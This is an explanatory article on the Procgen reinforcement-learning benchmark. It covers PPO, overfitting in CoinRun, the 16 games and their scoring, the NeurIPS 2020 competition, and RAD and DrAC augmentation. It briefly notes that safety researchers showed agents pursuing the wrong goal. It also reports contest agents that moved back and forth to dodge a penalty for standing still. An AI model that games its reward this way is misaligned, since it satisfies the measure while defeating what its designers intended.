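# Procgen in Reinforcement-Learning Generalization Research

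## Why reinforcement learning needed separate training and test levels

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI released in December 2019 alongside the paper *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers use it to study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A generator builds each level from an integer, called the seed, that determines the layout, artwork and placement of objects, so a new seed gives a new level. Researchers can therefore train a program on a few hundred levels and test it on levels not used in training. Most work with Procgen measures how much of the program's skill carries over to the new levels. Since 2021, AI safety researchers have also altered the games to show that a program can keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal.

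### States, rewards and values

The learning program, or agent, acts in an environment that is in some state *s* at each time step. In a video game, the state is the positions and speeds of everything in the level. The agent usually sees only an observation of the state, such as the image on the screen. It picks an action *a* (move left, jump), and the environment moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward. An episode runs from the start of a level to its end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during the episode. The states, actions, rewards and rules for moving between states together form a Markov decision process.

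The agent's policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives a probability for each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities from the image. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines the value of a state as the expected return starting from that state, which depends on the agent's future behavior. The value function *V*(*s*) is the agent's learned estimate of this value. Training usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, often 0.99 or 0.999, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for slightly less than early ones.

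The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. If an agent at the edge of a pit would earn 6 more points on average, but 8 if it jumps now, then jumping has an advantage of 2 and walking on must have a negative advantage. The agent has to estimate these numbers from play. The simplest estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the previous state.

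### Proximal Policy Optimization

The standard training algorithm on Procgen is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO plays for a while with the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and then makes several passes over that batch of experience, raising the probability of actions that turned out well and lowering the probability of the others. The trouble is that the batch describes the old policy. After a few passes the new policy may have drifted so far that the advantages no longer apply to it, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated passes over the plain objective often wrecked the policy. PPO maximizes this instead:

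$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

θ is the network's weights, the expectation is an average over the batch, and Â is the estimated advantage. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2.

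Suppose the old policy jumped at the pit with probability 0.5, and the advantage of jumping was 2. An update that raises the probability to 0.6 makes the ratio 1.2 and this term of the objective 2.4. Raising the probability to 0.7 makes the ratio 1.4 and the plain product 2.8, but the clipped product stays at 2.4, so the minimum is still 2.4 and the further increase doesn't improve the objective. Now suppose that jumping was a mistake, with an advantage of −2, and that the update still raised its probability to 0.7, perhaps because the same weights serve other states where jumping is right. The plain product is −2.8 and the clipped one is −2.4, so the minimum is −2.8. The term therefore keeps the full penalty, and the next step pushes the probability back down.

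The clip removes the incentive to move far from the old policy but doesn't forbid the move. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the clip bounds neither the ratio nor the overall distance between the old and new policies. It still works well in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint.

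The policy and the value function can share one network. The training objective then also includes the value function's squared prediction error and an entropy bonus, a small term that encourages the policy to keep its choices spread out. Later work on Procgen questioned sharing the network.

### Scoring well by memorizing

For most of the 2010s, researchers tested reinforcement-learning agents on the same games they had trained on. The most popular testbed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. Its original version had no randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same sequence of button presses always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how an algorithm called the Brute could exploit this. The Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried, replays the best sequence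 found so far and occasionally tries a random deviation. An earlier evaluation had put it ahead of the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. In the paper's own five-game comparison, it beat DQN, the best-known neural-network agent for Atari, on two.

Machado and colleagues then made the controls unreliable, so that at each step the game repeated the previous action with probability 0.25. In the game Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123.

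Adding a little noise to the actions is enough to reveal an algorithm that replays a fixed list of moves. Memorization is harder to detect in a neural network that recognizes a level and recalls what to do in each part of it, because the network still remembers what to do after a stray action. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested for this kind of memorization in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using randomly generated mazes in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on others. Agents could reach the best possible training reward with every training set, but their test rewards varied greatly, and those trained on 10 mazes did badly on every type of maze.

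In their other, more telling experiment, they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, with probability up to one half, and kept the flips fixed for each maze. At one half, an object's appearance doesn't predict its reward, so an agent can do well in a maze only by remembering it. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the optimum. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, they collected much more reward than an untrained agent. Unreliable controls and random starting positions, the usual safeguards on Atari, did not reliably prevent or reveal this memorization.

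An agent can therefore score well on its training levels while having learned almost nothing about the game. Justesen and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a single level of a game modelled on Zelda. The agents scored near the maximum on that level but often did worse than random play on others. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, complained that the field tended to "train on the test set", and split the levels of Sonic the Hedgehog into a training set and a test set. But Sonic has few levels, and agents struggled to learn anything general from them, which made progress hard to measure.

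### A family of levels and the gap

A generator can supply many levels, and it also allows a clear definition of the test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a contextual Markov decision process, which is a family of decision processes, each labelled with a context *c*. In Procgen, a game is the family, a level is a member, and the seed is the context. The context may affect the starting state, the rules, the rewards and the screen's appearance. It stays fixed throughout an episode, and a probability distribution over contexts determines how often each level appears.

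The experimenter picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The agent learns for a fixed number of steps on the training set alone, and the experimenter then measures its average return on the test set with no further learning. This is zero-shot generalization. (On Sonic, by contrast, an agent could practise for a million steps on the test levels.) The generalization gap of a policy π is the difference between the two averages:

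$$\text{GenGap}(\pi)=R(\pi,\ \text{training levels})-R(\pi,\ \text{test levels})$$

In the usual Procgen protocol, agents train on levels from 200 random seeds and are tested on levels from the full range of seeds, so both sets come from the same distribution. The gap between training and test scores therefore measures only how much performance drops on new levels from the same generator. An agent with no gap may still fail if the generator changes.

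A smaller gap also doesn't always mean a better agent. An agent that averages 9 points on training levels and 6 on test levels has a gap of 3, while one that averages 4 on both has a gap of zero but is worse at the game. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy will probably have a gap near zero, and that a method can shrink the gap just by lowering the training score. They recommend judging methods by test performance first and using the gap as a supplement. The gap also means little when the test levels are harder than the training levels, a problem that appears in the first results.

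### CoinRun, 2018

The study that led to Procgen, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in December 2018. In it, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues credit the Sonic benchmark and Zhang's mazes with holding out test levels earlier. They added CoinRun, a game built to test generalization and simple enough for existing algorithms to master, and systematically measured how many training levels an agent needs. CoinRun later became the first Procgen game.

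In a CoinRun level, the player's character starts at the far left and the only coin is at the far right, though safety researchers later moved it. The character must get past obstacles, some of them moving, and touching one is fatal. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. An episode ends when the agent collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps, so its average return measures the share of levels it solves. The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel colour image centred on its character, with two small squares painted in the corner to show its speed.

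Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth drew a fresh level for every episode and met about two million. At that rate an agent with 100 levels replays each one some 20,000 times. They ran the experiment five times with each of two image networks: Nature-CNN, a three-layer convolutional network from earlier Atari work, and the deeper IMPALA network, whose residual blocks let signals skip past layers. The success rates, in per cent, were these:

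| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 30 | 99 | 30 |
| 500 | 98 | 37 | 99 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 39 | 98 | 66 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 43 | 98 | 79 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 51 | 98 | 87 |
| 8,000 | 89 | 61 | 98 | 93 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 70 | 98 | 94 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 77 | 98 | 96 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solves nearly all of them but fewer than a third of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that overfitting, meaning skill specific to the training levels, was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Earlier work on transfer had used far fewer levels.

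The Nature-CNN agent in the bottom row never sees a level twice, so it has nothing to memorize, yet it still shows a 14-point gap between training and test scores. This is because the training levels came in three grades of difficulty, while Cobbe and colleagues used only hard levels in the test set to get a sharper signal. The difference in difficulty therefore accounts for part of every gap in the table. A better comparison for each test score is the test score of the same network trained on unlimited levels. IMPALA comes within about two points of its unlimited-level score with 8,000 levels, while Nature-CNN is still seven points short with 16,000.

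The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, a second game in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, IMPALA with an added memory module solved 99% of its training mazes and 67% of the test mazes when it trained on 16,000 mazes. It needed about 256,000 training mazes to reach 97% on the test mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, a larger and harder variant of CoinRun with many coins, the gap between training and test performance nearly disappeared by 6,400 training levels.

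The choice of network made one of the largest differences. With 500 levels, both networks had nearly mastered the training set, so the 18-point gap between them on the test set reflects how well each generalized. With only 100 levels, the deeper network brought no benefit. An even larger version, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better still at 500 levels. Networks larger than that brought diminishing returns and took longer to train.

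Cobbe and colleagues then kept the training set at 500 levels, went back to the smaller IMPALA network and tried the standard remedies for overfitting from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples:

- L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, noticeably narrowed the gap. The best penalty was 10⁻⁴.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also narrowed it, but by less. The best rate was 0.1, and these agents needed twice as many training steps.
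- Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using the statistics of the current batch, gave a significant boost to test performance when they placed it after every convolutional layer.
- A modified form of cutout, which covers random rectangles of each image with random colours, gave a boost too. Cobbe and colleagues expected other kinds of image alteration to work about as well, with the best choice varying from game to game.

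These comparisons use three runs per setting. Cobbe and colleagues also do not describe a third set of levels for choosing the penalty and the dropout rate, so the best figures probably overstate slightly how well those two methods work. In a blog post, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI invited other researchers to train on the same 500 levels and compare test scores directly.

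Adding randomness, either by replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones or by using a larger entropy bonus, improved generalization more than any of the four borrowed techniques. However, these agents trained for 512 million steps and the L2 agents for only 256 million. The finding is in tension with Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, where unreliable controls had failed to stop agents memorizing. Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect to vary a lot between games and to be smaller in games that already involve a lot of chance.

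Combining cutout, batch normalization and L2 regularization gave test scores only slightly better than the best of them alone, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that all three addressed the same underlying problem. Adding randomness to these methods helped little, and they could not explain why.

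## The Procgen benchmark and its first results, 2019–2020

The number of levels an agent needed to generalize had already differed widely between CoinRun and RandomMazes. Procgen's 16 games let researchers check which findings held across games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Karl Cobbe and three colleagues at OpenAI, describes the games, two standard ways of using them and a first round of experiments.

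### The games

In every game the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions, which stand for combinations of buttons. Some actions do nothing in some games. The common format lets a researcher run one training program on all 16 games without changing the network.

The seed also determines when enemies and objects appear during play. Nothing else is random, so the same moves in the same level always have the same result.

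Each game has an easy and a hard mode, which differ in the range of levels the generator draws from. In both modes, some levels are much harder than others. The OpenAI team recommended 200 million training steps per game in hard mode, which took about 24 GPU-hours, and 25 million in easy mode, which took about 3. A person plays at roughly 15 steps a second, so 200 million steps would take five months of nonstop play.

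Three of the games matter most for later research:

- **CoinRun** is the game from the 2018 study, with one change. The image no longer includes the two small squares that showed the character's speed, which makes the game considerably harder.
- **Maze** puts a mouse in a maze with a single piece of cheese, the only source of reward. The mazes range in size from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25.
- **Heist** hides a gem behind locks of up to three colours in a maze. The player has to find the key of each colour to open the matching lock, and the keys it holds appear in the top right corner of the screen.

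The table lists all 16 games. Its last two columns give the easy-mode constants used to put scores from different games on a common scale.

| Game | What the player does | R_min | R_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Runs right, past saws, enemies and chasms, to a coin | 5 | 10 |
| StarPilot | Dodges and shoots enemies in a scrolling shooter | 2.5 | 64 |
| CaveFlyer | Steers a starship through caves to a friendly ship | 3.5 | 12 |
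| Dodgeball | Hits enemies with balls without touching the walls | 1.5 | 19 |
| FruitBot | Steers through gaps in walls and collects only fruit | −1.5 | 32.4 |
| Chaser | Collects orbs in a maze while enemies give chase | 0.5 | 13 |
| Miner | Digs for diamonds under falling boulders | 1.5 | 13 |
| Jumper | Searches an open world for a carrot, with a compass | 3 | 10 |
| Leaper | Crosses lanes of cars, then a river on floating logs | 3 | 10 |
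| Maze | Finds the cheese | 5 | 10 |
| BigFish | Eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones | 1 | 40 |
| Heist | Collects keys, opens locks and takes the gem | 3.5 | 10 |
| Climber | Climbs platforms and collects stars | 2 | 12.6 |
| Plunder | Sinks enemy ships and spares friendly ones | 4.5 | 30 |
| Ninja | Jumps between narrow ledges to a mushroom | 3.5 | 10 |
| BossFight | Dodges a large ship's fire until its shields drop | 0.5 | 13 |

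The OpenAI team believes that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable. Some levels have other faults. In about 7% of Jumper levels, for example, the player starts on top of an enemy or the goal, so the episode ends after one step. OpenAI has left such faults in place so that new results stay comparable with published ones.

### Two protocols

Researchers use the games to measure two things. One is sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a fixed amount of play. For this, the agent trains and is tested on the full range of levels, so it meets a new level in practically every episode. With no separate training set, there is no generalization gap to report.

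The other measures generalization in the sense of the previous section. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels, 500 in hard mode or 200 in easy mode, and is again tested on the full range. By default the training levels have the lowest seeds, starting from 0, so different laboratories train on the same ones. The test may draw a training level by chance, but there are so many seeds that this hardly affects the score.

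Training on unlimited levels and training on a small set of levels are easy to confuse, because the test score is an average over all levels in both protocols. A paper that reports only a test score on easy mode after 25 million steps could have used either. If a new method raises the score with unlimited levels, the improvement may come entirely from faster learning, so it doesn't show that the agent generalizes better from a small set. OpenAI's own experiments use both protocols, but its comparison of algorithms uses only unlimited levels.

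### Normalized return

Raw scores are on different scales, from a maximum of 10 in CoinRun to 64 in easy StarPilot. To average over games, the OpenAI team rescales the average return *R* in each game:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

CoinRun's normalization constants are 5 and 10 in both easy and hard modes. The coin is worth 10 points, so an agent that solves 80% of levels averages 8 points, and its normalized return is (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. An agent that solves half the levels gets 0, and one that solves 40% gets −0.2. A one-point difference in average return changes the normalized score by 0.2 in CoinRun but by less than 0.03 in easy BigFish.

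R_min is the score of an agent trained with its image blanked out, not the score of random play. Such an agent can still learn actions that work without seeing the level. In CoinRun it reaches the coin in about half of the levels, presumably because running and jumping to the right is often enough.

R_max, the score that corresponds to a normalized return of 1, was set in three ways. In 11 games it is the highest score the rules allow. In CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, the Procgen team generated many levels and averaged the most an agent could collect in each. In StarPilot and FruitBot the practical maximum was not obvious, so the team trained PPO for 8 billion steps, judged the resulting agents to be very close to optimal, and used their scores. A normalized return of 1 in these two games therefore means only that an agent matches those PPO agents.

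The benchmark's overall score is the mean of the 16 normalized returns. The team preferred the mean to the median because it had designed the games to be about equally hard, so no small group of them should dominate the score.

### How many levels an agent needs

The main experiment in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* repeated the CoinRun study on all 16 games. PPO agents trained for 200 million steps in hard mode on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and were then tested on held-out levels, with four runs per setting. Agents strongly overfitted the small training sets in almost every game. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap, which agrees with the 2018 CoinRun result.

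OpenAI's release post, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that agents begin to do reasonably well on new levels after training on 500 to 1,000 levels in every game, far fewer than the 10,000 needed to close the gap between training and test performance. The team chose 500 levels for its hard-mode protocol because generalization starts to take effect near there. With far fewer levels, nearly every method would get poor test scores, and with 10,000 there would be little gap to study.

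In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the training score. In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as examples are added, because a larger set is harder to fit. The team attributes the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains levels of many difficulties, and what an agent learns on the easier ones helps it get a first reward on the harder ones. With a small set, it may never get that reward.

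A side experiment fits this curriculum explanation. For each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, the team picked one hard level on which random play almost never earns any reward, and trained PPO on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average return was 0 in all eight games. PPO can therefore fail on a single level of a game that it can learn from many levels. But the team chose these levels for their difficulty, and it did not test the explanation more directly by varying the mix of easy and hard levels while keeping the total number fixed.

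Another experiment imitated the way researchers had trained agents on Atari. Each episode presented the same levels in the same order and ended when the agent failed. The team used easy mode to make learning more tractable. Agents became competent on the first several levels in most games, and their training scores rose steadily. When the team put the levels in random order at test time, the scores collapsed because the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

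The agents rarely got past the 20th level, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a fixed order from the effect of training on so few levels.

In the standard runs with 500 training levels, agents overfit heavily in most games. In a few games the gap between training and test scores was small only because the agents did badly on the training levels too.

### Wider networks, and PPO against Rainbow

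The team next compared four image networks under both protocols, with three runs each. One was the small Nature-CNN, and the others were versions of the IMPALA network with one, two or four times the usual number of channels per layer. Multiplying the channels by four multiplies the number of weights by about 16. The team divided the wider networks' learning rate by the square root of the widening factor and kept all other settings the same.

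Wider networks did better both when trained on unlimited levels and when tested on new levels after training on 500, though the gains varied by game. Nature-CNN learned almost nothing. In the CoinRun study it had mastered its training levels when there were few of them, so the wider variety of hard-mode games was more demanding for it than CoinRun alone. Since 2024, researchers have made further gains by changing the network's design.

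The default agent sees only the current frame, so it can't tell directly how fast things are moving. The team tried giving it the last four frames or adding a memory module, but neither made much difference in most games. The memory module helped in Jumper, where the agent has to search a large world, but made training unstable in Leaper and Ninja.

The team compared PPO with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the Atari agent DQN. Unlike PPO, Rainbow estimates the value of each action and learns from a large store of past experience. With its default settings, Rainbow learned almost nothing. The team suspected that the variety of levels made Rainbow's updates too noisy, so they ran eight copies in parallel and averaged the updates, which helped a great deal. PPO still performed much more consistently across the 16 games, although Rainbow was clearly better in several. The team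 could not explain Rainbow's failures in the others. Since both agents trained on unlimited levels, the comparison doesn't show which generalizes better from a small training set.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

In 2020 OpenAI and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a Procgen competition at the NeurIPS conference. The organizers ranked all entrants together under the same limits. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

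Participants submitted training code, and AIcrowd ran it. The code had to train a new agent for each game with at most 8 million steps and 2 hours on one GPU. Each protocol had its own track, with unlimited training levels for sample efficiency and 200 for generalization. The finalists' code ran on the 16 public games and on four games that participants had never seen, called Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Agents trained on the hidden games too, so these games tested whether a training method worked on games it hadn't been designed for.

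AIcrowd explained that PPO makes real progress in 8 million steps but still has far to go on most games, which leaves room for better methods. It chose 200 levels because that made the generalization gap neither too large nor too small in many games. In the AIcrowd forum thread *Several questions about the competition*, the organizers wrote that they would test all agents on easy-mode levels.

The contest drew 545 people, and 10 teams reached the final. These are the finalists' mean normalized returns over all 20 games, with the organizers' PPO baseline:

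| Team | Base algorithm | Generalization | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Alpha | not given | 0.519 | 0.707 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.494 | 0.639 |
| Gamma | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| zero | Soft Actor-Critic | 0.470 | 0.643 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | PPO | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 |
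| Paseul | not given | 0.396 | 0.585 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

Phasic Policy Gradient is a variant of PPO that OpenAI published in 2020. It trains the value function partly in separate phases that reuse old experience.

The generalization rankings in the table are uncertain because other accounts conflict with them. Amazon Web Services (2020), which sponsored the contest, named Dipam Chakraborty and Nhat Quang Tran as winners of the generalization track, with a method based on Phasic Policy Gradient. That description fits team Gamma, which is fifth in the table. Blake Wulfe of team TRI (Toyota Research Institute) wrote in *NeurIPS 2020 Procgen Competition* that his team came first in sample efficiency but second in generalization. Mohanty and colleagues write that the top two generalization teams both used Phasic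 Policy Gradient, but their table has MSRL's PPO in second place. The sources agree that TRI won on sample efficiency.

AIcrowd announced that it would average three training runs for each finalist, but Mohanty and colleagues define the final score as the best of the three. Taking the best run makes every score a little too high and favours methods with highly variable results. Therefore, small differences in the table, such as the 0.01 between MSRL and Alpha in generalization, mean little.

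The most useful result is that teams greatly improved PPO without changing the basic algorithm. MSRL did this with a larger network, an L2 penalty on the weights and an extensive search over settings such as the learning rate and discount factor. Its generalization score was 0.53, against 0.20 for the organizers' PPO. That difference of 0.33 is four times the gap between MSRL and the top score. Much of a new method's lead over PPO with default settings may therefore come from tuning, at least under a limit as tight as 8 million steps. Almost all the finalists tuned their settings, and ttom found that doubling the width of the IMPALA network gave the largest single improvement.

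The two tracks also ranked the teams very differently. Joao Schapke's method came second on sample efficiency and eighth on generalization, while MSRL came seventh on sample efficiency and second on generalization. Across the ten finalists, the rank correlation between the two tracks is about 0.3. Even allowing for the doubts about the generalization scores, a method's score with unlimited levels does not reliably predict its score with 200.

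TRI's winning entry combined existing ideas. Wulfe and his colleague Adrien Gaidon used a single-network version of Phasic Policy Gradient, shifted the images at random during the value-training phases, and rescaled the rewards. They also subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever an action left the screen unchanged. This penalty helped a lot in Miner, where agents stopped walking into walls. However, some agents learned to move back and forth instead of standing still, and the penalty didn't work in games like Chaser, where moving enemies constantly change the image. Wulfe concluded that such contests favor engineering over new algorithms, and doubted they were a good way to discover new methods.

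His account also shows people overfitting to the games they could see. TRI finished seventh on the public leaderboard, which used only six of the public games, but first in the final evaluation. Wulfe suspected that some rivals had picked their methods to suit those six. He had tried to pick his own to suit the hidden games, because the leaderboard revealed some information about them and he believed they would count for half the final score. Mohanty and colleagues' formula gave each game in the final evaluation equal weight, so the four hidden games counted for a fifth.

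Several popular ideas didn't help. Extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states made training slightly faster but left performance about the same. Networks with memory were too slow, and additional training objectives for learning better image features lowered the scores. The two-hour limit probably explains some of these failures, since slower methods got fewer updates. Mohanty and colleagues report mixed results for data augmentation. TRI and Gamma relied on it, though Gamma had to leave a good share of the images unaltered to keep the policy stable. MSRL found no benefit from augmentation after tuning PPO.

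## Data augmentation with RAD and DrAC, 2020–2021

The competition did not settle whether altering an agent's images improves its performance on new levels. Two papers from 2020 had studied this more closely, one of them on all 16 games.

An agent that trains on 200 levels sees 200 combinations of artwork and layout. In a CoinRun level with a purple sky and a crate just before a pit, the network can learn to jump at the edge of a pit, or to jump when the sky is purple and the crate is at a certain spot on the screen. Both rules earn the same reward in training, but only the rule about pits works in other levels. If the training program randomly recolours each image or shifts it by a few pixels, the colour of the sky and the exact position of the crate stop being reliable cues, while the pit remains one. Researchers have long trained image classifiers in the same way, since a photograph of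 a cat still shows a cat after cropping.

Augmentation can only remove the cues that it varies. Changing a maze's colours, for example, leaves its layout the same, so an agent can still memorize the route to the cheese.

### RAD

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, tried the simplest version of the idea and called it RAD. With PPO it works like this:

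1. The agent plays with its current policy, and the program stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The program draws a small batch of stored images and alters each one at random. When the network receives several consecutive frames at once, all of them get the same alteration, so that movement stays visible.
3. PPO makes its usual update, with the altered images in place of the originals.

The learning algorithm stays exactly as it was. Laskin and colleagues examined ten transformations, of which translate and window were new:

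- **Crop** cuts out a random patch of the image.
- **Translate** puts the whole image at a random place in a larger empty frame.
- **Window** blanks out everything outside a random patch and leaves the patch where it was.
- **Grayscale** removes the colour from some of the images.
- **Cutout** covers a small random rectangle with black.
- **Cutout-colour** covers it with a random colour.
- **Flip** mirrors some of the images left to right.
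- **Rotate** turns the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- **Random convolution** passes the image through a network layer with random weights, which changes its colours.
- **Colour jitter** adds noise to the hue, saturation and brightness.

On six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, RAD beat every other method that learned from images. Cropping both shifts the image and hides its edges, so Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately and found that shifting produced nearly all the gain. Because these tasks have no separate test levels, the result concerns how fast an agent learns rather than generalization.

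To study generalization they used three Procgen games in easy mode, with 100 or 200 training levels, 20 million steps and three runs per setting. They tried eight of the ten transformations, leaving out translate and window. The average returns on test levels were these:

| Transformation | BigFish, 100 levels | BigFish, 200 | StarPilot, 100 | StarPilot, 200 | Jumper, 100 | Jumper, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
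| None (PPO) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Crop | 5.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Cutout | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Cutout-colour | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Grayscale | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Colour jitter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Rotate | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
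| Random convolution | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Crop raised the BigFish score by more than half with 200 training levels and nearly tripled it with 100. An agent trained with crop on 100 levels beat plain PPO trained on 200, so in this game augmentation helped more than doubling the number of levels. In StarPilot, cutout-colour on 100 levels also beat plain PPO on 200, while crop on 100 levels only matched it. These gains were over very weak play; a perfect BigFish score is 40.

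The table also shows that BigFish agents scored lower with seven of the eight transformations than with no augmentation when 200 levels were used. With 100 levels, colour jitter and random convolution reduced the BigFish score to 1.0, the same as an agent gets with its image blanked out. Random convolution also nearly halved the StarPilot score with 200 levels.

In Jumper, no augmentation helped with 200 levels, although the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to Jumper requiring agents to cope with new maps, and probably to remember where they have been. To check whether augmentation helps when only the appearance is new, they trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels that used half of the game's visual themes and tested them on 1,000 levels that used the other half. Random convolution, colour jitter and cutout-colour all improved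 generalization more than crop did, although one of the three had been the worst transformation in BigFish and StarPilot.

### What altered images do to PPO's ratio

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that RAD's third step is a mistake. PPO learns from actions that the old policy chose, and its probability ratio corrects for the mismatch. The agent chose its actions while looking at the original image *s*. RAD computes the new probability from the altered image *f*(*s*), so the ratio becomes

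$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid f(s))}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a\mid s)}$$

Before the first update, the new and old policies are the same network, so the ratio of their action probabilities should be exactly 1. But RAD computes the new probability from the augmented observation *f*(*s*) and the old one from *s*, and the network can give different probabilities for the two. Raileanu and colleagues point out that some transformations would make the ratio arbitrarily large.

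Suppose an agent at the edge of a pit jumps or walks on with probability 0.5 each. Jumping has an advantage of 2 and walking on has an advantage of −2. The program recolours the image before any learning takes place, and the same network now gives jumping a probability of 0.7.

- If the agent jumped, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. With ε at 0.2, the plain product is 2.8 and the clipped one is 2.4, so PPO uses 2.4.
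- If the agent walked on, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The plain product is −1.2 and the clipped one is 0.8 × −2 = −1.6, so PPO uses −1.6.

In both cases the clip is active, so this image contributes no gradient to the policy. The clip is meant to limit how far the policy moves during an update, but here the new colours triggered it.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the recoloured pit is hard to recognize, and the network gives jumping a probability of only 0.1. The ratio is then 0.2, and PPO's objective rewards raising the probability on this image to 0.6 before the clip takes effect. That is six times its starting value, although the clip is meant to limit the increase to a factor of 1.2. The objective also leaves out the network's current probability of jumping on the original image, which the agent will see when it next plays, so updates to the shared weights may change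 that probability by any amount.

Using the altered image in both the numerator and the denominator would make the ratio start at 1. Raileanu and colleagues also reject this, because the old policy never acted on altered images and the correction must use the probabilities with which it chose its actions.

Averaged over the old policy's actions, RAD's unclipped objective is the expected advantage of a policy that sees *f*(*s*) and acts in *s*. Increasing it is reasonable if the augmentation leaves the right action unchanged, which may be why crops worked so well. The argument against RAD is strongest for transformations that change the network's output a lot, such as random convolution, and weakest for small shifts.

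### DrAC's two extra losses

Raileanu and colleagues' alternative is data-regularized actor-critic, or DrAC. It leaves the altered images out of PPO's objective and uses them only to teach the network that the alteration doesn't matter. A loss on the policy penalizes any difference between the action probabilities for the two versions of an image:

$$G_\pi=\text{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(a\mid f(s,\nu))\right]$$

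The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The symbol ν stands for the random details of the alteration, such as how far to shift the image. A loss on the value function does the same for the predicted return:

$$G_V=\left(V_\phi(s)-V_\phi(f(s,\nu))\right)^2$$

DrAC maximizes PPO's full objective minus the two penalties:

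$$J_{\text{DrAC}}=J_{\text{PPO}}-\alpha_r\,(G_\pi+G_V)$$

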